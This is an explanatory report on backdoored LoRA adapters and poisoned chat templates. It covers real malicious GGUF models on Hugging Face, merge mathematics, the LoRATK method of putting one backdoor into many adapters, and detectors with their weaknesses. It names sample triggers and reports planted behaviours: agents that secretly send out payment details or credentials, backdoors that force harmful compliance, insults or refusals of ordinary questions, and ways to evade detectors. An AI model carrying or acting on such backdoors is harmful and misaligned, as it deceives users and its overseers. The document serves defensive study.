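The researchers also ran a small test with a shopping agent. In all four triggered runs, it sent invented payment details to a server they controlled and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three runs without the trigger.

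*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same basic attack, in which a template adds a backdoor instruction to the general instructions. Because the attacker does no training, the attack takes far less skill than poisoning an adapter. It can be less precise, though, because it depends on the model correctly interpreting and following the instruction every time.

### The malicious models of November 2026

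*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published by the security project Malspark, describes the first large scan to find such templates in real attacks. The scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. It found five malicious GGUF models, uploaded by two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

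| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by November 27 | 1,946 | 482 |
| Effect of the template | The model begins every answer with a command that starts a malicious program hidden in the model file | If a message contains "What is", the model receives a false order to download and run a script |
| What the attack needs | The user copies the command and runs it | The user has given an agent permission to run commands |

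Mir2k's hidden program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take webcam pictures. Programs that run GGUF models ignore the part of the file that contained it, so the model worked normally. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, emphasizes that chatting with the model doesn't infect the computer. Nobody recovered timdedid's script, so its purpose is unknown.

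ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), a detailed summary of Düzgün's findings, reports that the Mir2k account created its repositories on November 22. The two models' templates were clean at first, but Mir2k replaced them on November 26. This is consistent with Düzgün's statement that the attacker activated the templates days later.

Reports differ on whether the original uploads were harmless. *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article by 黃 on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes the files as completely clean at first. Düzgün reports that the malicious program was already inside them, and this account is more reliable because it comes from examining the files. People who downloaded a model before November 26 therefore had the program on their disks, but not the template that would make the model print the command. They would have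 received the new template only if they downloaded the file again.

All five models were still online on November 27. 黃 reports that Hugging Face had removed them by November 29, after 2,807 downloads. No other report seems to give a removal date, so the date is less certain than the rest.

The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, as the report acknowledges, and many people who downloaded the models may never have run the command. Some of the 379 downloads added after November 27 may have come from researchers who had read the report.

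Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 templates, and fewer than one in 100,000 belonged to a model it reported as malicious. It read the templates and the bytes of the files without running any model, so the count of five doesn't measure how many models have backdoors in their weights. The medical adapter, for example, would pass the scan. The scan could also have missed a disguised template, or one that an attacker activated the day after the scan.

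Hugging Face's malware scanners didn't flag Mir2k's models, according to ThreatRoundup. The scanners also raised no warning about a poisoned Phi-4 model that Fogel and colleagues uploaded as a test and later removed.

### Which template an adapter's user gets

The experiments and the November attacks all involved complete models, but an adapter's repository may also include a chat template. For models in the safetensors format, the template is usually in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`.

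Nobody appears to have measured how often people use templates from adapter repositories. In Hugging Face's own software, the template comes with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, so which template is used depends on where the user's script loads the tokenizer from.

| How the user runs the adapter | Template that normally applies |
|---|---|
| The script loads the tokenizer from the base model's repository | The base model's |
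| The script loads the tokenizer from the adapter's repository | The adapter's, if the repository has one |
| Someone has merged the adapter into a model and saved it as GGUF | The one inside the GGUF file, unless the program uses its own |
| The user specifies a template file | That file |

The publisher can influence which chat template users load, because many people copy the sample code from the model card. If that code loads everything from the adapter's repository, users get the publisher's template without deciding to trust it.

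Programs also differ in how they treat the template in a GGUF file. LM Studio loads it automatically. Fogel reported in 2025 that llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang often use a built-in template for standard models, but the attack worked in all four in the later experiments. The settings may explain the difference. In the shopping agent test, for example, the researchers gave llama.cpp the altered template as a separate file, so the test doesn't show whether llama.cpp would use a template inside a GGUF file by default. Anyone serving an adapter to others should specify the template instead of relying on a default.

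### Comparing a template with the original

Unlike an adapter, a template can usually be compared with an original in the repository of the company that made the base model. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that shows every line that differs between the templates in two GGUF files. Comparing templates is much more reliable than reading one alone, because their backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

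The comparison also works on a large scale. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a scan by the software company Splunk of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. The scanner saved time by downloading only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is. Hodgkinson then removed duplicates and grouped similar entries, which left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, none of them malicious.

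A template that differs from the original isn't necessarily malicious. Hodgkinson found that publishers had mostly changed the style or adapted the template to different software. Some changes make a model safer. When Fogel and colleagues combined safety instructions with templates that mark the user's message as untrusted, the average refusal rate for hostile prompts rose from 61% to 73%.

Fogel and colleagues consider a simple comparison impractical for a whole hub because it would flag every legitimate change. They suggest scanning instead for suspicious combinations, such as a template that searches the user's message for a phrase and then inserts an instruction. An attacker can disguise such a combination, but honest publishers have little reason to disguise text in a template. A reviewer could therefore reasonably reject any template that contains disguised text.

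People could also review these templates by hand, because many models share the same one. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. One person spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 13 working weeks.

False alarms are a smaller problem for someone checking a single adapter. The simplest precaution is to ignore the adapter's template and use the base model's. If the adapter then performs badly, its publisher may have trained it on a different prompt format, and the user can read the few lines where the two templates differ. The user should check the template in the downloaded file rather than the one on the web page, and either keep that version or repeat the check after every update.

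## What happens when adapters are loaded, combined and republished

Using the base model's chat template keeps a publisher's hidden instructions out of the prompt, but the adapter's weights still take effect. The strength of that effect depends on how the user combines the adapter with the base model and with other adapters. Combining adapters also lets an attacker put one backdoor into many of them with little effort, and the resulting files may no longer name the adapters they contain.

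### Three ways to use an adapter

A user can attach an adapter to a base model that is already in memory. The program keeps the adapter's matrices separate and adds their output to that of each frozen layer. Transformers, the main library for running these models, can load, switch and delete adapters this way, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. Someone who suspects the medical adapter can switch it off, ask the same question again and compare the answers.

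A server can hold several adapters at once and select one for each request. In vLLM's documentation, the client puts the adapter's label, for example `sql-lora`, in the request field that normally holds the model's name. The server can process requests for the base model and its adapters in the same batch, according to vLLM's *LoRA adapters*. The operator chooses the labels, so a label such as `medical-assistant` need not match any repository's name.

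Some servers can also fetch new adapters while running. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the company's Dynamo server software can load an adapter from a Hugging Face address without a restart. vLLM leaves run-time loading off unless the operator enables it, and warns against using it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. The warning is sensible because anyone who can send the loading command can put a stranger's weights into a live service.

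The third option is to merge the adapter into the base model, which PEFT does with its `merge_and_unload` function. Lelle writes that users often merge and deploy adapters after at most a quick sanity check. A merged model has no adapter to switch off, so the before-and-after comparison requires a separate copy of the original base model.

### Adding two adapters together

People also combine adapters with each other, for example to get medical knowledge and a plain writing style in one model. Let B₁A₁ be the medical adapter's correction to a weight matrix W, and B₂A₂ the style adapter's, with each adapter's constant α/r already included in its B. The combined matrix is

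W′ = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂,

where the user chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. With equal weights of one half, this becomes

W′ = W + ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂.

Each adapter now acts at half strength. Suppose that, on a question about ringing in the ears, the base model scores general advice 3 points above the supplement brand. At full strength, the medical adapter adds 4 points to the brand's score, which puts the brand 1 point ahead. The style adapter affects neither score. At half strength, the medical adapter adds only 2 points, so general advice stays 1 point ahead. If the user sets both weights to 1 instead, the backdoor works as before.

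The scores are invented, and a real model has many layers whose effects don't simply add up, so halving the weights won't reliably disable a backdoor. But the example shows why the same backdoor can survive one merge and disappear in another without anyone having looked for it. A second adapter could also raise or lower the brand's score, and some adapters may be harmful only in combination.

### How the merge options differ

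PEFT's `add_weighted_adapter` function combines adapters, but not all of its options compute the sum above. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains the main options.

| Option | What it combines | Extra cross terms? |
|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Places the adapters' matrices side by side, which gives the exact weighted sum of the BA products | No |
| `svd` | Adds the BA products, then approximates the sum with a new, smaller A and B | No |
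| `linear` | Adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together | Yes |
| `ties`, `dare_linear` | Remove some of the numbers in A and B, then combine what is left | Yes |
| `ties_svd`, `dare_linear_svd` | Do the same to the BA products | No |

The cross terms come from multiplying out the two sums. With both weights at 1, the `linear` option gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

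Neither publisher trained the last two terms. In B₁A₂, the style adapter's A responds to an input, and the medical adapter's B determines what to add to the output. This could in principle make the brand recommendation appear on questions without the trigger, or interfere with the recommendation when the trigger is present.

Cross terms also depend on details of the adapter files that have no effect when each adapter runs alone. Doubling B₁ and halving A₁ leaves the medical adapter's own behavior unchanged, but it doubles B₁A₂ and halves B₂A₁. Two versions of an adapter that give identical answers on their own can therefore produce different merged models.

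A merging weight of one half has different effects in different programs. The linear formula in AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* multiplies each adapter's two matrices, A and B, by the weight, so a weight of one half reduces their product to a quarter of its strength.

The `cat` option avoids these problems, and Hugging Face recommends trying it first, but it makes larger files because two rank-16 adapters become one of rank 32. TIES and DARE, the methods behind the last two rows, aim to reduce interference between adapters. TIES removes the smallest numbers and uses the majority sign where adapters differ, while DARE removes numbers at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Neither method can distinguish a backdoor from a useful skill. For both, Hugging Face's *Model merging* suggests starting with a weight of 1.0 for every adapter, so a user who follows the guide doesn't deliberately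 weaken any of them.

### LoRATK: one backdoor in many adapters

In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues merged a backdoor-only adapter into many useful adapters without further training, as an attacker could. They tested how well the backdoor still worked and how much of their skill the useful adapters kept.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and a later test used the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The useful adapters covered commonsense reasoning (eight tests), medical exam questions (MedQA) and short programming problems (MBPP). For each area, the researchers made adapters in five layouts, which differed in the layers they changed, for a total of 15 useful adapters per base model.

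The researchers tried three planted behaviors: complying with harmful requests, insulting the user, and refusing to answer ordinary questions. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". Each prompt contained one of these phrases in some experiments and all three in others.

The table gives results for prompts with one phrase, averaged over the layouts and planted behaviors. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behavior appeared. In the feed-forward merge, the backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward layers, which come after the attention layers and process each word separately. The full-layout merge uses parts of two backdoor adapters so that the result changes the same layers as many ordinary adapters do.

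| Base model and task | Task score before | Feed-forward merge: task score / attack success | Full-layout merge: task score / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5 | 84.8 / 95.8% | 84.7 / 95.8% |
| Llama, medical | 65.0 | 62.7 / 98.0% | 62.5 / 98.1% |
| Llama, programming | 43.7 | 34.9 / 99.6% | 34.0 / 99.6% |
| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2 | 80.5 / 82.4% | 85.5 / 70.5% |
| Mistral, medical | 60.0 | 42.2 / 99.0% | 54.5 / 99.3% |
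| Mistral, programming | 34.3 | 14.5 / 98.9% | 24.6 / 99.3% |
| Qwen, medical | 71.5 | 71.4 / 19.8% | 70.5 / 97.6% |
| Qwen, programming | 56.2 | 55.1 / 19.9% | 53.6 / 98.2% |

Before merging, the backdoor adapters worked almost perfectly. On Llama, they worked nearly as well after merging, and the commonsense and medical adapters lost less than 3 points on average. A downloader would still see a large benefit on the commonsense tests, where Llama scores 70.4 without an adapter. For the two layouts most common among shared adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average loss on the commonsense tests was under 1 point.

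The attack also worked on an adapter that imitates the television character Sheldon Cooper, the kind of adapter that role-playing communities share. It succeeded 96.4% of the time, and the adapter's score fell from 26.8 to 26.2.

Other merges damaged the useful skill. Llama's programming score fell by a fifth, and Mistral's fell by more than half after the feed-forward merge. Someone who tried such an adapter might well abandon it before the backdoor did any harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to the base model's family.

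The failure on Qwen is harder to interpret. Attacks using the feed-forward merge succeeded at most 1.5% of the time when the adapters changed only attention layers, but about 98% of the time when they also changed feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. For one of the attention-only layouts, the two methods combine the same kinds of layers at the same listed weights, yet on programming one succeeded 0.2% of the time and the other 98%. An unreported difference in the set-up or an error seems more likely than natural resistance in Qwen.

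A later experiment supports that reading. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests, applied the feed-forward merge to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model refused 98–99% of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% afterward. Its accuracy on the useful task changed by about a percentage point or less. The survey's other model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, refused at most 2% of the requests to begin with, so the merge could hardly reduce its refusals.

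Liu and colleagues trained the useful adapters in LoRATK themselves, so the study doesn't show how often the method would work on the varied and sometimes faulty adapters on Hugging Face. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences between methods may be chance, although averaging over many combinations makes this less likely.

### What it costs to poison adapters in quantity

Liu and colleagues report a one-time cost of less than $1 for having a language model prepare some of the backdoor's training examples, not counting the computing time to train the backdoor adapter. Merging also reduces the number of training runs, which matters more. Retraining every LoRA shared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in May 2025 to add a backdoor would have taken 796 runs, while merging requires training only one or two backdoor adapters for the whole set, followed by simple arithmetic on small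 files.

Merging can also preserve task performance better than retraining. When the researchers continued training Llama's commonsense adapters on the backdoor examples, attack success was almost 100%, but the average task score fell from 87.5 to 41.3.

The attacker still needs a separate backdoor adapter for each base model. Someone also has to create the accounts, write the model cards and attract users, and the study didn't measure any of that work. The study shows that producing the files would take few resources, but it doesn't show that people would download them.

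### Defenses that the study tested

Merging an attention-only adapter with a feed-forward backdoor produces an unusual layout. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than ten harmless adapters typically share it, so a hub could reject that layout with few false alarms. This check would not catch the full-layout merge, because the resulting adapter has the same layout as hundreds of others.

They also merged the infected adapter (weight 0.6) with a "safety" adapter (weight 0.4), an existing method for reducing toxic answers. Attack success fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for the medical adapters and to 98.5% for the programming ones. The safety adapter did not stop the backdoors in these tests, and its designers never claimed that it would.

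Two further measurements suggest that the backdoor would be hard to notice. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected text is to a language model, rose by an average of 3.6% in the infected model's output, which is too small a change to identify individual answers. Incomplete versions of the trigger set off the insults 4.2% of the time and the refusals 3.6% of the time, so users would seldom discover the backdoor by typing something close to the trigger.

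### When a backdoor survives a merge

The first version of the paper, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has a different design, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those above. It used Llama-2-7B, one programming adapter and one mathematics adapter. One backdoor made answers about Joe Biden negative, and the other inserted "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained the backdoor directly into a useful adapter. They then tested what happens when a user combines the infected adapter with a clean one or loads it on a different base model.

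| Infected adapter | Answers mentioning Amazon, adapter alone | Merged with a clean adapter | Loaded on Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 60% |
| Programming | 85% | 55% | 15% |

The backdoor weakened in every case but never disappeared. These merges added the adapters' A and B matrices separately, which creates cross terms that may partly explain the weakening. For the later study, Liu and colleagues chose PEFT's `cat` option because it merges adapters accurately.

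Attack success depends on how heavily each adapter is weighted in the merge. In one LoRATK test on Llama, giving both adapters a weight of 0.5 instead of 1 reduced the feed-forward merge's attack success from 91.4% to 66.6% and slightly improved the useful skill. But increasing the backdoor's weight to 1.5 also reduced attack success, to 71.0%, and lowered the task score by 14 points. Too large an adjustment to the model probably damages it in general.

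Honest users may choose lower weights to protect an adapter's skills. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that naive merging lowered scores by 10.5 points on a test of school mathematics and 18.3 points on a programming test, while a weight of one half caused no measurable loss on the mathematics test. Lowering the weights may also weaken a backdoor by accident. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes weakening backdoors deliberately, by averaging a suspect model with several others. In an average of five models, each model's changes have a weight of one fifth. The other models can also contain backdoors, as long as the backdoors use different patterns.

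Averaging models may dilute harmful behavior, but it also dilutes useful skills that the other models lack. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) merged a model trained on clean data with one trained on backdoor data, and the merged model had the abilities of both. The infected adapters in the safety test also kept most of their effect at a weight of 0.6.

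Whether a backdoor survives merging also depends on the behavior it triggers. In one LoRATK merge on Llama, the backdoor and the useful adapter changed the same two attention matrices. The backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests still worked every time, while those that made it produce insults or refusals each worked only 1% of the time. Perhaps compliance survives more easily because the base model can already answer harmful requests, and the adapter only has to stop it from refusing.

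The backdoor's location within the adapter also matters. In a test of the insult backdoor on Llama, removing the adapter's feed-forward part reduced attack success from 100% to zero, while removing any one of the other parts had no effect. Removing the feed-forward part had a similar but smaller effect in the 2024 experiments, where mentions of Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35%. Deleting that part therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, and in many adapters it would probably remove some of the useful skill too.

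A defender who knows the trigger can do somewhat better. Liu and colleagues trained a "defensive" adapter on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger and merged it with the infected mathematics adapter. Mentions of Amazon fell from 92.5% to 75%, and fell further when they doubled the training data, but the backdoor remained. A downloader rarely knows the trigger, so this defense is mainly useful after someone has found the backdoor.

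A mismatched base model can also weaken a backdoor, as the Llama-2-chat results show, and users may create such a mismatch unknowingly. *Audit Before You Merge* checked four candidate adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and found that two had a silent mismatch in the base model's version. A mismatched adapter can also make it look as if merging has destroyed the model's other skills.

### What remains of the adapter's name

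Suppose someone downloads the medical adapter, combines it with the style adapter, merges the pair into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and publishes a quantized copy for home computers.

| Step | What the user saves | Where the medical adapter's name appears |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The adapter's weights, configuration and card | In the repository name, and usually on the card |
| Combine the two adapters | A new A and B for each layer, with a new configuration | Only where the user writes it |
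| Merge into the base model | A full set of model weights | Only where the user writes it |
| Quantize to GGUF | A single file | Only where the user writes it |

When combining adapters in PEFT, the user names the new adapter, which the example in Hugging Face's guide calls "merge". After that, whether it can be traced to the medical adapter depends on what the publisher puts in the lineage record. Searching for the medical adapter's hash won't find the new file, because its weights are different.

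The weights can still hold some evidence of where they came from. Someone who has the original base model can subtract its weights from those of the merged model. If the user combined the adapters with `cat` at equal weights of one half, the difference is

W′ − W = ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂.

Two rank-16 adapters give a difference of rank 32 at most, apart from small rounding errors, whereas full fine-tuning would normally give a much higher rank. An investigator could therefore infer that the model probably contains low-rank adapters. With a copy of the medical adapter, the investigator could also check whether the columns of B₁ lie in the column space of the difference.

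Quantization makes this test less reliable because it rounds every weight, and the rounding errors may be as large as the adapter's changes. The investigator also needs a suspected adapter to compare with the merged model, so the test is impossible if the publisher has deleted the medical adapter and nobody kept a copy.

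## How well tests and detectors find hidden triggers

A careful downloader would test the medical adapter on the task advertised on its card before merging it into a model. This test exposes a broken adapter or exaggerated claims on the card, but rarely a backdoor. Researchers have therefore built detectors that search for the trigger or for traces of it in the weights. Some work very well in the laboratory, but mostly on attacks similar to those their makers designed them to catch.

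### Running the advertised task

Lelle measured how little testing an adapter on its advertised task reveals about a hidden trigger. The adapter was the prompt filter that lets hostile prompts through if they begin with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle trained many versions of it at rank 16 on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 546 ordinary examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones for each version. The test set had 116 other prompts, 60 of them hostile.

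| Poisoned examples | Ordinary prompts classified correctly | Hostile prompts let through with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 94.5% | 31.1% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 72.8% |
| 24 | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

The figures for 15, 20 and 24 examples are averages of three training runs, and the others come from one run each. The clean adapter and the one trained with 25 poisoned examples each classified 111 of the 116 ordinary prompts correctly, so this test could not distinguish them.

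With around 20 poisoned examples, success depended partly on which examples the attacker picked. This variation offers little protection, because an attacker can test each adapter before publishing and discard the weak ones. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples were enough for 96% success. A lower rank weakened the backdoor. At rank 8, 25 examples gave only 53% success, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

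*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* tests an attack called CBA on six adapters that other people had published, for tasks such as answering medical questions, writing database queries and masking personal information. A language model writes sample inputs, and the target adapter answers them. The attack keeps varying the inputs until new ones no longer activate parts of the adapter that earlier ones missed. The attacker then trains a heavily poisoned adapter on these samples and merges it with the original, keeping the original's values where they matter most for the task.

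The paper reports that the poisoned copies kept their task performance. On four of the six adapters, CBA also produced 50–70% fewer false activations (the planted behavior appearing without the trigger) than earlier attacks. This makes testing harder, because a false activation is one of the likelier ways for a tester to discover a backdoor by chance.

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakLoRA*, trained adapters for the useful tasks and the attack together, adjusting the training to reduce interference between the two goals. They report that, compared with earlier LoRA attacks, attack success improved by 16.0% and performance on the useful tasks by an average of 16.5%. These results suggest that an attacker can strengthen a backdoor without making the adapter less useful, but they don't show that the adapters match clean ones, because both comparisons are with other attacks.

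A test that gives an agent a 2025 date will miss a trigger that requires a 2026 date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally unless its instructions give a date in 2026, in which case it also sends out the user's credentials. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible answers.

### Trying phrases that might be the trigger

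Lelle's behavioral detector puts various phrases in front of hostile prompts and checks whether any of them change the adapter's answers. For each phrase, r is the share of hostile prompts that the adapter labels harmless. With m phrases, the detector calculates

- mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / m
- gap = the largest r − the mean.

The gap is the difference between the best phrase's success rate and the mean rate across all phrases. A large gap indicates that one phrase works much better than the rest, while a high mean indicates that many phrases work. For an adapter with 25 poisoned examples in its training data, the best of 21 phrases let every hostile prompt through and the mean rate was 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02.

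Lelle then scored 34 adapters, 4 of them clean and 30 with between 15 and 24 poisoned examples. The scores had an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.908. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every poisoned adapter scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An AUC of 0.908 here means that about 109 of the 4 × 30 = 120 pairs are in the right order.

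| Phrases tried | Gap: AUC | Gap: poisoned adapters caught | Mean: AUC | Mean: poisoned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, with other RFC citations but not the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with no RFC citations | 0.908 | 25 of 30 | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

The counts use the lowest threshold that flags none of the four clean adapters. The backdoored adapters had learned to respond to RFC citations in general, so "RFC 9110" worked almost as well as the planted phrase. A tester who doesn't know the planted phrase can therefore still find the backdoor by trying a similar one. All the misses in the bottom row were adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable.

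It is hard to predict which phrases will count as similar, though. Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data, and it responded mainly to "per". In the two adapters with strong backdoors, phrases that began with "per" let through 84–90% of hostile prompts, compared with 6–10% for other phrases. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", a nonsense phrase that Lelle included as a control, worked at least 85% of the time.

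Another trigger was much harder to find. Lelle planted "system override authorized by admin token A7X" in three Qwen adapters, where it worked 79% of the time on average. Slightly reworded versions often worked too, but RFC citations and other unrelated phrases almost never did. When the list contained nothing resembling the trigger, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one had 0.029, so the gap did not distinguish them. The mean caught two of the three, and the other was right at the threshold.

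*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors it tested. In LoRATK, however, incomplete triggers seldom worked, so testers can't count on finding a backdoor with only part of its trigger.

To use the method, a tester must also know what a bad answer looks like. This is easy for a filter with two labels, because the attacker must want hostile prompts labeled harmless. For the medical adapter, a tester would have to think of ringing in the ears and also realize that they should look for a supplement brand. Lelle tested only the filter, so these experiments don't show how well the detector works on an adapter that writes free text.

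### Measuring the weights

Lelle's other detector never runs the model. The adapter corrects seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in total. For each one, the detector multiplies B by A and measures the size of the product as

√(sum of the squared entries) / √(rows × columns).

It then calculates the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, which shows how unevenly training changed the different matrices.

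On the same 34 adapters, this number was between 1.024 and 1.052 for the clean ones and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the poisoned ones (all times 10⁻⁴). The ranges don't overlap, so the AUC is 1.000. The calculation doesn't require guessing the trigger, takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, and caught every adapter that the phrases had missed.

The result did not hold for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 19 poisoned ones on that model, and the AUC fell to 0.65. The statistic ranged from 5.78 to 6.32 × 10⁻⁵ for the clean adapters and from 5.73 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ for the poisoned ones, so the ranges are almost the same. The random starting point of each training run affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Lelle tried 19 statistics of this kind on the larger model, and the best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a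 clean one.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation failed again, but the average size perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence because, with three adapters in each group, a useless statistic would rank all the poisoned ones highest one time in 20, and there were many statistics to choose from.

The threshold also has to match the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to adapters of other ranks, it flagged none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and all of the clean ones at rank 32. The configuration file gives the rank, so a defender can correct for this. The calculation also needs to include the constant α, because otherwise a publisher could halve every number in B and double α, which would halve the measured sizes without changing the adapter's behavior.

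The behavioral detector transferred better to other models. With the threshold from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tried on the 7-billion-parameter model and passed the one clean adapter. The gap was at least 0.38 for the poisoned adapters and 0.016 for the clean one. The detector also classified all four Llama adapters correctly. These results are encouraging, but they include only two clean adapters.

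### How little four clean adapters can prove

Lelle's detectors raised no false alarms on the four clean adapters in the main experiment, but Lelle had set the thresholds just high enough to ensure this. The result is therefore little evidence of how the detectors would treat other clean adapters. A detector that flags 53% of clean adapters would still pass all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so by the usual statistical standard the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

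A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest and exceeding a threshold set by the other four. Something similar seems to have happened in the admin-token experiment, where a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, although the list of phrases was slightly different. Lelle expects the thresholds to rise with more clean adapters.

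Real adapters also vary much more than these four, which differed only in their random starting points. Hobbyists use different data, ranks and training times, and any of these could produce unusual weights or answers without a backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labeled clean models "suspicious" in an initial trial with three backdoored and five clean models. According to the paper, a proper assessment would need independent models and legitimate adaptations.

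### What other detectors assume

Other researchers have tested more adapters or tried to recover the trigger itself. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a classifier on the weights of adapters they knew to be clean or poisoned. Microsoft (2026), in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, announced research toward a scanner that runs a suspect model to find its trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the weights alone.

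| Detector | What the defender needs | Attackers who know of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle's phrases | The base model, test prompts with known answers, and a phrase similar to the trigger | Not tested |
| Lelle's weight statistic | Clean adapters for the same base model and rank | Not tested |
| PEFTGuard, by Sun and colleagues | Many labeled adapters, poisoned and clean, with the same matrix sizes | Tested, but only by altering finished weights |
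| Microsoft's scanner | A trigger that is a fixed phrase and that the model has memorized | May miss triggers trained to ignore near misses |
| Khilar's method | The base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it | Tested by training against the detector, which defeated it |

Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters for their benchmark. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on adapters for Llama-2-7B when it had been trained on examples of the same attack, and training on as few as 100 adapters gave 97% accuracy.

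The classifier did much worse on attacks it hadn't been trained on. The researchers trained it on one of four attacks and tested it on each of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, its accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Its AUC was often much higher, reaching 0.965 in one combination with 64% accuracy. The classifier ranked most adapters in the right order, but its cutoff was wrong, and a defender who has never seen the attack doesn't know where to move it. Training on three attacks at once and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on the remaining attack to 90–95%, though all four attacks came from the existing literature.

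Sun and colleagues also let attackers train a copy of the detector and adjust their finished adapters until the copy classified them as clean. They concluded that evading the detector greatly reduces an adapter's performance, but their figures support this only for the stronger adjustments. With one moderate adjustment, 65% of the poisoned adapters passed as clean, ordinary accuracy stayed at 97.1%, and the trigger still worked 79% of the time, which many attackers would accept. Attackers might do better by training adapters to evade the detector from the start, which the study didn't test.

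Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorizing some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gets the model to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's output and attention. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behavior in advance. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, one of the strongest results so far. When the planted behavior was insecure code, which varies more from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

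This approach gets less useful evidence when the trigger is a subject or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only 1 of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner tries 510, so it tested only the scanner's premise. Still, the medical adapter could be similarly hard to detect, since patients describe ringing in the ears in many different words. *You Are the Trigger* also mentions backdoors that respond to short strings scattered across a conversation, and those triggers would be difficult to reconstruct as one phrase.

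Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is of little use, because two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore scores each token by how far its measurement stands out from those for the same token in several clean models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In tests on two small models, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

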